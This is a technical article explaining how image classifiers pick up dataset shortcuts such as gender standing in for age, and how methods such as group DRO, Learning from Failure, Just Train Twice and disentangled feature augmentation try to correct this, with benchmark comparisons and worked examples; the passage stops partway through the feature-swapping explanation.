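# Debiasing image classifiers by recombining features of training examples: methods, comparisons and limits

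## Biased training sets and the shortage of exceptions

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes those numbers until the network's answers match the labels that people have given to thousands of example pictures. Because the procedure relies only on these examples, the network can match a label by detecting an irrelevant feature that nearly always accompanies it. The network will then fail on pictures where one appears without the other. Preventing this is called debiasing. One family of debiasing methods, based on recombination, makes new training examples by combining attributes from different existing ones.

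Suppose a classifier is trained to label faces "young" or "old", and nearly all the young people in the training set are women and nearly all the old people are men. Age is the *intrinsic attribute*, which defines the class. Gender is the *bias attribute*, which does not define the class but correlates with the label in the training set. Young women and old men are *bias-aligned* examples because they fit this correlation, while old women and young men are *bias-conflicting* examples because they break it. The *conflict ratio* is the share of training examples that are bias-conflicting.

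More formally, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, call a dataset biased when H(y | b) ≈ 0, meaning that knowing the bias attribute b leaves almost no uncertainty about the label y. If one face in 200 is an exception, and the exceptions are split evenly between two classes of equal size, knowing a person's gender reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to about 0.045 bits. They call an example bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the bias attribute classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule gets it wrong.

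### How a correlation becomes a shortcut

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM); many papers just write "vanilla". Given N training pictures x with labels y, it looks for the classifier f with the smallest average loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss ℓ is a penalty for a bad answer. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Every example counts equally, so the few exceptions in a biased training set have little influence on what the classifier learns.

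The face example comes from a real dataset, BFFHQ. Its most common version has 19,200 training faces, of which 19,104 are bias-aligned and 96 are bias-conflicting. A classifier that ignores age and answers "young" for every woman and "old" for every man would be right on all the bias-aligned faces and wrong on all the bias-conflicting ones. Its training accuracy would be 19,104 / 19,200 = 99.5%, half a percentage point below that of a classifier that judged age perfectly.

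The exceptions matter more to the loss than to the accuracy. If the gender rule is 99% confident in every answer, its average loss is about 0.033, compared with 0.693 for a classifier that gives each label even odds. Gender alone therefore removes about 95% of the loss. But the 96 exceptions account for roughly 0.023 of the remaining 0.033, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. ERM therefore does put some pressure on the network to get the exceptions right, but only late in training, and the network can respond either by learning what age looks like or by memorising 96 faces.

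Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Their simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort them almost perfectly, but guessed at random once the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned their location. In a less artificial case, a classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

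In the stars-and-moons training pictures, shape and location both fit the labels, so nothing in them shows that shape is the intended rule. Developers normally test on a random part of their data that they set aside, but this part has the same correlations as the rest, so a gender rule that scores 99.5% in training will score about 99.5% on the test set too. To expose the shortcut, they have to test on data in which the correlation is weaker or absent.

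Nam and colleagues found that a correlation between the label and a bias attribute does harm only when the bias attribute is the easier of the two to learn, which may explain why a network would rely on gender when age is also visible in the picture. They trained networks to read handwritten digits in a set where 99% of the images had a colour tied to the digit. Accuracy on test images without that tie was 50.34%, against 96.41% for a network trained on data with no correlation. When they made colour the label and the digit the bias attribute, keeping the correlation just as strong, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100% without the correlation.

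They also tracked the losses during training. Where the bias was harmful, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly dropped to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples first rose and only later began to fall. Several methods in later sections depend on this order to find the exceptions without anyone labelling them. The basic explanation has held up. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) still argue that so many examples carry the bias attribute that exploiting it is the easier way to reach a low average loss.

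### The three benchmarks

Most of the work on recombination reports results on three datasets, all of them deliberately constructed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, the paper that introduced feature swapping, used all three. At a nominal conflict ratio of 0.5%, its training sets look like this:

| Dataset | Intrinsic attribute (label) | Bias attribute | Aligned images | Conflicting images |
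|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 54,751 | 249 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | image corruption | 44,832 | 228 |
| BFFHQ | age | gender | 19,104 | 96 |

Colored MNIST starts from MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits. Its builders pair each digit with a different one of ten colours and colour most images accordingly, so that nearly every 0 might be red. In the version of Nam and colleagues, each colour varies a little around its central value, and a bias-conflicting digit gets a colour belonging to one of the other nine. At a nominal conflict ratio of 0.5%, the dataset has 249 exceptions, about 25 per digit. They make up only 0.45% of the images, probably because the intended exceptions were coloured at random from all ten colours and one in ten got its own digit's colour. The dataset also comes with conflict ratios of 1%, 2% and 5%, but even at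 5% it has only 2,449 exceptions.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 does the same to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. The bias attribute is the type of damage to the image. Most planes have artificial snow over them, most cars frost and most birds fog, while most ships are pixelated. Lee and colleagues applied the strongest of the five available levels of damage, which makes the benchmark hard even without the bias, because it removes some of the information needed to recognise the object. Papers also differ in which ten corruptions they use. At the 0.5% ratio, ordinary training reached 17.93% on one of the two versions built by Nam and colleagues and 23.08% on the version of Lee and colleagues, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

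Kim, Lee and Choo (2021) built BFFHQ (Biased FFHQ) in *BiaSwap* from photographs of real faces in the Flickr-Faces-HQ collection. "Young" means aged 10 to 29 and "old" means 40 to 59, which leaves out people in their thirties. They introduced the bias by choosing which photographs to include, without editing the images. That makes BFFHQ the most realistic of the three, but it is also the most awkward because age and gender show in the same parts of a face, whereas a digit's colour can change without affecting its shape.

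Papers use the name BFFHQ for different tasks. Kim and colleagues used a conflict ratio of 1%, twice that of Lee and colleagues. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) swaps the two attributes, making gender the label and age the bias attribute. Given the experiment with digits and colours, the two directions may not be equally difficult.

A fourth common dataset, Waterbirds, involves classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most of its waterbirds appear against water. All of these benchmarks are extreme by design. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that the share of aligned examples is usually above 95%, while the biases they measured in real collections are much weaker and patchier.

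### What the test scores measure

Papers report three accuracies. *Conflict accuracy* counts only the bias-conflicting test examples, *aligned accuracy* counts only the bias-aligned ones, and *average accuracy* covers the whole test set. Average accuracy therefore depends on the proportion of aligned examples in the test set, which differs between benchmarks.

In the Colored MNIST test set of Nam and colleagues, every digit appears equally often in every colour. Only one test image in ten is therefore bias-aligned, and average accuracy is one tenth aligned accuracy plus nine tenths conflict accuracy. This makes the average a decent guide to conflict accuracy. A classifier that used only colour would score 10%. Ordinary training at the 0.5% ratio scored 28.15% on the conflicting images and 35.34% on average, which implies that it classified nearly every aligned image correctly.

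Average accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor guide when there are only two ages and two genders. A balanced BFFHQ test set has four equal groups, and two of them, young women and old men, are bias-aligned, so a classifier that predicts age from gender alone scores 50%. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, ordinary training scored 98.60% on aligned faces and 51.03% on conflicting ones. The average, about 75%, makes a badly biased classifier look passable. Lee and colleagues gave this as their reason for including only bias-conflicting faces in their BFFHQ test set, where using gender no longer raises a classifier's score.

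Ordinary training scored 56.87% on that test. Predicting age from gender alone would have scored 0%, so the trained network had evidently learned something about age as well, though not much, since random guessing would score 50%.

A conflict-only test can be misleading, however. A classifier that labels every woman "old" and every man "young" would score 100%, even though it ignores age and gets every bias-aligned face wrong. No serious method produces a classifier this extreme, but a method can drift in that direction if it pushes the network hard enough towards the exceptions, and conflict accuracy alone will make the drift look like progress.

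Kim and colleagues reported aligned and conflict accuracy on BFFHQ at a 1% conflict ratio for ordinary training and for Learning from Failure (LfF). LfF, a method from Nam and colleagues, gives bias-conflicting examples more weight. It raised conflict accuracy from 51.03% to 55.61% but cut aligned accuracy from 98.60% to 59.85%. Despite its gain of about four and a half points in conflict accuracy, LfF would have scored about seventeen points lower than ordinary training on a balanced test set.

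That comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival method and reports its own run of LfF, so it deserves some suspicion. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) ran LfF at the same ratio and found a similar but milder trade-off. Conflict accuracy rose from 57.26% to 60.72%, while average accuracy on a balanced test set fell from 78.05% to 73.37%, which implies that aligned accuracy fell from about 99% to about 86%. The loss on aligned faces evidently varies a great deal with who runs the method, which is a good reason to want both conflict and aligned accuracy every time.

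Some later papers report enough to calculate aligned accuracy. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) gives average and conflict accuracy on a BFFHQ test set that is half aligned and half conflicting. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) also reports both figures for BFFHQ, but for Waterbirds it reports worst-group accuracy. This is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst, so high accuracy on one group cannot make up for low accuracy on another.

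### Ninety-six faces

Reweighting addresses the imbalance by making the exceptions count for more in the loss. BFFHQ has 199 aligned faces for every conflicting one, so multiplying the loss on each conflicting face by 199 gives the two groups equal total weight. Predicting age from gender, which was right for 99.5% of the faces, is then right for only half of the total weight and no longer produces a low loss. Resampling has a similar effect by drawing the exceptions more often. Both methods need a way to identify the exceptions, which can't be done from the labels "young" and "old" alone.

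Even if that problem were solved, there would still be only 96 faces. A large network can memorise 96 faces without learning anything general about age, and the more heavily they are weighted, the more memorising them lowers the training loss. Lee and colleagues' central argument is that a few exceptions show only a few of the forms a class can take, however often the network trains on them. For example, if none of the 25 or so off-colour sevens has a bar through its stem, reweighting cannot add one that does.

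The aligned examples do have that variety. The 19,104 aligned faces show thousands of ways of looking young or old, each paired with the expected gender. If a method could combine the age from one face with the gender from another, it could produce any number of young men and old women, with far more variety than the 96 originals. Whether that works depends on whether age and gender can be separated in a face, which is far from certain. A developer with a biased training set therefore has to decide whether to rely more heavily on the few exceptions or to make more of them.

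## Reweighting and resampling the exceptions, 2019 to 2021

Relying more heavily on the few exceptions is simple if someone has recorded the bias attribute of every training image, which in BFFHQ is the gender of each face. The developer splits the faces into four groups by age and gender, then weights or samples them so that every group counts equally. With sampling, a batch of 64 faces contains about 16 old women and 16 young men, although the same few faces appear in many batches.

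### Group DRO

Fixed weights equalise how much each group counts. They don't equalise how well the network does on each group, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore minimised the loss of whichever group is worst, a method they call group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO):

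$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and n_g for the number of training examples in group g. Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group, with the weights summing to 1. It draws an example, multiplies its group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1 again. It then adjusts the network to reduce ℓ, in proportion to q_g. A group with high losses quickly gains weight, then loses it as its losses fall.

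Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, whose 4,795 training images include only 56 waterbirds on land, and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In CelebA the label was hair colour (blond or dark) and the bias attribute was gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Drawing equally from the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%, so simple balancing achieved most of the same gain. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, balancing did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

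Better fixed weights might not close that gap. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. This can happen only when the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks.

Simpler baselines have also performed well. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that just balancing the classes can help. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) matched or beat group DRO by retraining the classification layer on held-out data.

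Group DRO needs a bias label for every training image. Labelling thousands of images is expensive, and the developer must first know what the bias is.

### Learning from Failure

LfF does not use these labels. Nam and colleagues instead assume that a network learns the bias attribute first, as it did in their experiments with digits and colours. This assumption is hard to check in advance for a new dataset. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that for natural images it is still unclear what exactly makes a feature easy or difficult to learn.

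The method trains two networks side by side. One is a biased auxiliary model, which should learn the bias attribute and as little else as possible. The other is the debiased model, which the developer will eventually use. To make the auxiliary model rely on the easy attribute, Nam and colleagues replace cross-entropy with generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. Nam and colleagues took their value of q, 0.7, from the paper that introduced the loss for training on mislabelled data.

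The effect shows in the gradient, which determines how strongly each example changes the network:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = -p^{\,q-1}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta} = p^q\left(-\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\right) = p^q\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

GCE thus multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p^q. This factor is 0.96 for an image the model gets right with p = 0.95, and 0.12 for one it gets wrong with p = 0.05. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the model's output for the correct label is 19 times as large for the second image as for the first. GCE reduces that ratio to about 2.4. Since the aligned images vastly outnumber the exceptions, training does little to correct the auxiliary model's mistakes on them.

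The debiased model learns from ordinary cross-entropy, with each image's loss multiplied by a weight:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_b(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_b(x) + \mathrm{CE}_d(x)}$$

CE_b is the biased model's cross-entropy on the image and CE_d the debiased model's. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of images from the training set.
2. Update the biased model with GCE.
3. Compute W for every image in the batch.
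4. Update the debiased model with cross-entropy multiplied by W.

Losses jump about from step to step, so Nam and colleagues compute W from a moving average of each image's losses.

In BFFHQ, a young woman is a bias-aligned example. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the debiased model gives it 0.70, the losses are 0.051 and 0.357, and W = 0.051 / (0.051 + 0.357) ≈ 0.13. An old woman is a bias-conflicting example. If the probabilities for her are 0.05 and 0.30, the losses are 2.996 and 1.204, and W ≈ 0.71. The image of the old woman therefore gets between five and six times as much weight as the image of the young one.

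That is still far short of the factor of 199 needed to balance BFFHQ. If the debiased model's probabilities stayed the same, W for the aligned face would have to fall to about 0.0036, which means the biased model would have to give the correct label a probability of about 99.9%. LfF therefore depends on a biased model that gives the correct label a probability near 1 on aligned images and a very low probability on the rest.

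An ablation by Nam and colleagues shows that LfF's gain depends on the loss used to train its auxiliary model. On Colored MNIST with 1% exceptions, ordinary training reached 50.34% average accuracy and LfF 74.01%. When they trained the auxiliary model with plain cross-entropy, LfF's accuracy fell to 49.90%. A network trained with cross-entropy partly learns the digits as well as the colours, so its errors no longer identify the exceptions.

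When exceptions made up only 0.5% of the training images, LfF raised average accuracy from 35.34% to 63.39% on Colored MNIST and from 17.93% to 31.66% on one version of Corrupted CIFAR-10. It beat group DRO, which used the bias labels and scored 59.67% and 29.26%. I would not read much into this result, because Nam and colleagues describe neither a strong penalty on large network weights nor early stopping in their training, and group DRO depends heavily on both. On CelebA hair colour, group DRO did slightly better on the conflicting images, scoring 83.40% against LfF's 81.24%.

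### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, simplified the idea by training the two models one after the other. They train an ordinary network for a limited number of passes through the data (epochs) and collect every training image it gets wrong into a fixed "error set". They then train a second network, also with an ordinary loss, on a dataset that contains each image in the error set λ times and every other image once.

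Just Train Twice (JTT) did better than LfF in their tests, though below group DRO with its bias labels:

| Method | Bias labels in training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| LfF | no | 91.2% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| JTT | no | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | yes | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

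On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Some of the other images were also useful. Landbirds on water, the other kind of exception, were about seven times as common in the error set as in the training data. Waterbirds on water fit the correlation, yet removing them from the error set cut worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because waterbirds of any kind are scarce in the training data. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered that accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the set's effect depended on how often each group appeared and hardly at all on which images represented it.

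Timing matters more. On Waterbirds, training of the first network had to stop after 40 to 60 epochs. If training stops too early, the network's mistakes are uninformative, and if it continues too long, the network also fits the exceptions and they drop out of the error set. Recomputing the error set during the second run also did harm. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues recomputed it every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

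Choosing the stopping time still requires bias labels, though only on a validation set, a separate collection of images used to compare settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% and LfF's from 78.0% to 44.1%. But the validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 images with bias labels were enough for 86.9%, although half as many gave only 76.0%.

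### Why the weights wear off

A large network trained long enough can fit every face in BFFHQ, with or without extra weight on the exceptions. Once it does, it is unclear what the extra weight would change.

For a linear classifier, the answer is nothing, in the long run. Suppose the classifier already gets every training example right, and let m_i be the margin of example i, meaning its distance from the decision boundary. Training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the classifier's numbers by a factor s, which leaves its decisions unchanged but makes them more confident. With a weight w_i, the loss on a confidently classified example is roughly

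$$w_i\, e^{-s m_i} = e^{-(s m_i - \ln w_i)}$$

Multiplying an example's loss by 199 has the same effect as reducing s·m_i by ln 199 ≈ 5.3. This is like moving the example 0.53 closer to the boundary at s = 10, but only 0.005 closer at s = 1,000. As s grows, the weights stop mattering and the boundary approaches the position with the largest margin to the nearest examples on either side.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether realistic networks behave the same way. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship left. Networks with different weights agreed on an average of 82% of test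 images, while networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine networks, which are steadier than single networks, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

Later studies had similar results. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analysed linear models and found that weights affect how fast training converges when the data are separable. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of weighting is strong early in training and then fades.

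Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, though, and their data had no deliberate bias. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested the reweighting of bias-conflicting examples directly in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They gave each CelebA group equal total weight and varied the size of the network. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. As the networks grew, the training errors vanished and the worst-group test error rose above 60%. Average test error fell over the same range, so a developer choosing by average error alone would have picked one of the worst networks for blond men.

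They explain this by how much a network has to memorise. Training tends to find the solution with the smallest internal numbers, and each example that a network has to memorise individually makes those numbers larger. In BFFHQ, a network that relies on gender has to memorise only the 96 exceptions. A network that relies on age has to memorise every face whose age is hard to see, whatever the gender. If those faces made up just 1% of the training set, there would be 192 of them, and relying on gender would keep the internal numbers smaller. Reweighting does not change this, because the number of faces to memorise stays the same.

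Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of the argument for a linear model with many pure noise features, which the model can use to memorise examples. Under their conditions, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while in a comparable setting a model without the noise features misclassifies less than a quarter. The theorem requires at least 99.95% of the examples to be aligned, an even more extreme imbalance than in BFFHQ, but their simulations show the same pattern at 90%, with worst-group error of about 55% for large models and 28.5% for the best small one. The proof also assumes that the bias attribute gives a cleaner signal than the intrinsic one, which they acknowledge may not hold in every dataset.

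### When reweighting does work

Since the weights lose their influence once a network fits everything, the obvious remedy is to stop it from doing so. One way is a strong L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squares of the network's numbers to the loss and so discourages large values. Another is early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs. In the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, both made a large difference to worst-group accuracy:

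| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until it fits the data | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The decline of ordinary training fits the explanation. A restricted network cannot get every training image right, and ERM leaves the errors in the smallest group, where they add least to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this. In the first row, which shows standard training, group DRO gains nearly 17 points on Waterbirds and does not improve on CelebA, though the paper's text reports no improvement under standard training.

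Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.0001, the standard setting for this kind of network, to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The gap between training and test accuracy was still 15.4 points for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, they added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune, so that small groups had to reach a lower training loss. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

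Byrd and Lipton also found that an L2 penalty restored some of the influence of the weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, did so too, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They considered this an unsatisfactory fix. The effect of a weight of 199 then depends on the strength of the penalty, so the developer has to find the right combination by trial and error, which again requires a validation set with bias labels.

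Discarding aligned examples works without any of this. In the 2020 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6%, though the two networks had almost the same average error. After aligned examples are removed, a network that relies on the bias attribute has to memorise a larger share of its training set, because half of the examples are now exceptions.

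But 3.4% of CelebA is still more than 5,000 photographs. A balanced subset of BFFHQ would contain at most 192 faces, so the developer would have to discard about 99% of the training set and nearly all its variety. Lee and colleagues designed their feature-swapping method, disentangled feature augmentation (DFA), to overcome this scarcity. In their tests on BFFHQ, LfF scored 62.2% on conflicting faces, only about five points above ordinary training.

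### Better biased models

Memorisation also damages the auxiliary model. Suppose the biased model in the LfF example memorises the old woman's face, and its probability for the correct label rises from 0.05 to 0.90. Her weight W then falls from 0.71 to 0.08, below that of the young woman, and she has almost no effect on the debiased model's training. GCE delays this but does not prevent it, since the exceptions remain in the auxiliary model's training set.

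BiasEnsemble, which Lee, Park and colleagues introduced in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2023), uses several biased models to identify images that probably break the correlation, removes them, and trains the final auxiliary model on the rest.

*Diffusing DeBias* trains the auxiliary model only on generated images, so the model has no real exceptions to memorise. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the biased training set and use it to produce 1,000 new pictures per class. With 99.5% of the real faces aligned, nearly all the generated "young" faces should be women and nearly all the "old" ones men. One variant of the method uses the auxiliary model as the biased model in LfF. The other marks real training images as exceptions when the auxiliary model misclassifies them with an unusually high loss, and passes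 the resulting groups to group DRO.

On BFFHQ, the group DRO variant reached 74.67% conflict accuracy and the LfF variant 70.93%, compared with 62.97% for the original LfF, 62.20% for JTT and 60.13% for ordinary training. On a balanced test set, the two variants averaged 81.27% and 83.15%, which implies aligned accuracies of about 88% and 95%. The LfF variant had the higher average because it lost less accuracy on the aligned faces. On Waterbirds, both variants roughly matched group DRO with real bias labels.

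Ciranni and colleagues say the auxiliary model avoids careful regularisation, but on BFFHQ they trained it with a penalty on large network weights 100 times as strong as on the other datasets. The generator also takes a lot of computing time. Training it on BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one data-centre graphics card, even with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

The BFFHQ result weakens the claim that 96 exceptions are too few. The synthetic pictures only help to find the exceptions, and the final classifier still trains on the same 96 conflicting faces as before. Part of the problem was evidently a failure to identify the exceptions, rather than a shortage of them, although even the better variant misjudges the age of about a quarter of the conflicting faces.

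## Swapping features between examples, 2021

The claim that a dataset's few exceptions are too few, however heavily a method weights them, rests on an experiment that Lee and colleagues ran before they built DFA. They wanted to know whether a network gains more from seeing the same exceptions more often or from seeing more distinct ones, so they varied the two separately. The pool of distinct bias-conflicting images came from either the 1% or the 5% version of a dataset, which for Colored MNIST means 491 or 2,449 off-colour digits and for Corrupted CIFAR-10 means 442 or 2,242 images. Each training batch of 256 images then contained either 2 exceptions (about 1%) or 128 (50%). The scores are average accuracies on test sets without the correlation:

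| Pool of exceptions | Exceptions per batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% version | 128 | 83.77% | 46.99% |
| 5% version | 2 | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| 1% version | 128 | 67.19% | 33.08% |
| 1% version | 2 | 49.91% | 23.98% |

Sampling rarely from a varied pool of exceptions beat oversampling a narrow pool, by nearly 11 points on Colored MNIST and by 3.6 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Compared with the worst setting, using five times as many distinct exceptions added 28 points on Colored MNIST, while drawing the same exceptions 64 times as often added 17. The 77.97% average on Colored MNIST is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs, but the Corrupted CIFAR-10 scores varied by less than a point and show the same pattern.

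Memorisation is the likely reason. With the narrow pool and 128 exceptions per batch, a network trains on each off-colour digit about 111 times for every pass through the aligned ones. With the varied pool and 2 exceptions per batch, it trains on each off-colour digit about once in six passes. The frequency of exceptions also matters, since oversampling them from the varied pool still added about 6 points on Colored MNIST and 10 on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

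However, the extra exceptions in this experiment, such as the red sevens from the 5% version, were all real images of handwritten digits. The experiment shows that adding more distinct real exceptions helps, but not whether synthetic ones would have the same effect. A developer who has only the 1% version has no more real exceptions to add.

### Two encoders, two classifiers

DFA tries to get the missing variety from the aligned images without generating any images. It works on feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image before it chooses a label. The part of the network that computes them is called an encoder.

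DFA has two encoders. E_i is meant to extract the intrinsic attribute of an image x as a vector z_i, and E_b is meant to extract the bias attribute as z_b. DFA joins the two vectors into z = [z_i; z_b], and two linear classifiers, C_i and C_b, each predict the label from the whole of z. On BFFHQ, each encoder is a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and z_i and z_b have 512 numbers each, so z has 1,024.

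Both classifiers therefore predict age, and neither ever receives a gender label. Only the losses make the two halves learn different things:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = W(z)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C_i(z), y\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{GCE}\big(C_b(z), y\big)$$

This adapts LfF, with C_b as the biased model, C_i as the debiased model and W computed from their losses as before. The number α sets the strength of the second term.

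Each classifier takes both vectors as input, so its loss would normally adjust both encoders, and E_b would start to learn about age from C_i's errors. Lee and colleagues prevent this by using the loss from C_i to update only C_i and E_i, and the loss from C_b to update only C_b and E_b.

The block stops C_i from changing z_b, but C_i still receives z_b as input. If the method is working, z_b contains gender information, so C_i can lower its loss by relying on gender.

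### The swap

After 10,000 iterations, meaning 10,000 batches, DFA begins to swap. It leaves the z_i vectors of a batch where they are and shuffles the z_b vectors at random, so that each image's intrinsic vector joins a bias vector from some other image. The result is z_swap = [z_i; z̃_b], where the tilde marks the shuffled part. Each swapped vector comes with two labels, y from the image that supplied z_i and ỹ from the image that supplied z̃_b:

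$$L_{\text{swap}} = W(z)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C_i(z_{\text{swap}}), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{GCE}\big(C_b(z_{\text{swap}}), \tilde y\big)$$

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{dis}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{swap}}$$

One training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch and compute z_i and z_b for every image.
2. Compute W from the two classifiers' cross-entropies on the unswapped vectors, and from it L_dis.
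3. Before iteration 10,000, update both encoders and both classifiers with L_dis alone.
4. After iteration 10,000, shuffle the z_b vectors together with their labels, compute L_swap, and update with L_total.

Swapping adds almost no computation, because the encoders have already produced the vectors and only the two linear classifiers have to run again. After training, DFA classifies a new image by applying C_i to the image's own two vectors.

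Lee and colleagues write all three loss weights as versions of λ, not always consistently, and their pseudocode leaves out α and β. The values they used were:

| Dataset | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% and 2% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% and 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BFFHQ | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |

The weights α and β probably made very little difference. They multiply only the losses that train E_b and C_b, and they are equal in every row, so they scale the whole training signal for that half of the model by one constant. Lee and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each signal by a running estimate of its size and so cancels a constant factor almost completely. This assumes that W is treated as a fixed number during the update, as it is in LfF. The weight that matters is γ, which they set ten times lower for BFFHQ than for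 the other datasets.

### A young woman and an old man

Suppose a BFFHQ batch contains a young woman and an old man, and the shuffle exchanges their bias vectors. Her z_i combined with his z_b should now represent a young man. C_i is trained to predict "young", the label of the image that supplied the intrinsic vector. C_b is trained to predict "old", the label of the image that supplied the bias vector, so that it keeps associating men with old age. His z_i combined with her z_b should represent an old woman, so the target is "old" for C_i and "young" for C_b.

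What this does to C_i is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "young" divided by the probability of "old". Because C_i is linear, its log-odds are a sum of one contribution from z_i, one from z_b and a constant:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{young})}{p(\text{old})} = a\cdot z_i + b\cdot z_b + c$$

Suppose the woman's z_i contributes 0.22 to the log-odds of "young", her z_b contributes 0.63, and the constant is zero. The total of 0.85 gives a probability p of 70%. C_i classifies her correctly, but mostly because she is a woman. If the man's z_b, which contributes −0.63, replaces hers, the log-odds fall to −0.41 and p falls to 40%. The cross-entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.92, and the size of the gradient with respect to the log-odds, 1 − p, doubles from 0.30 to 0.60.

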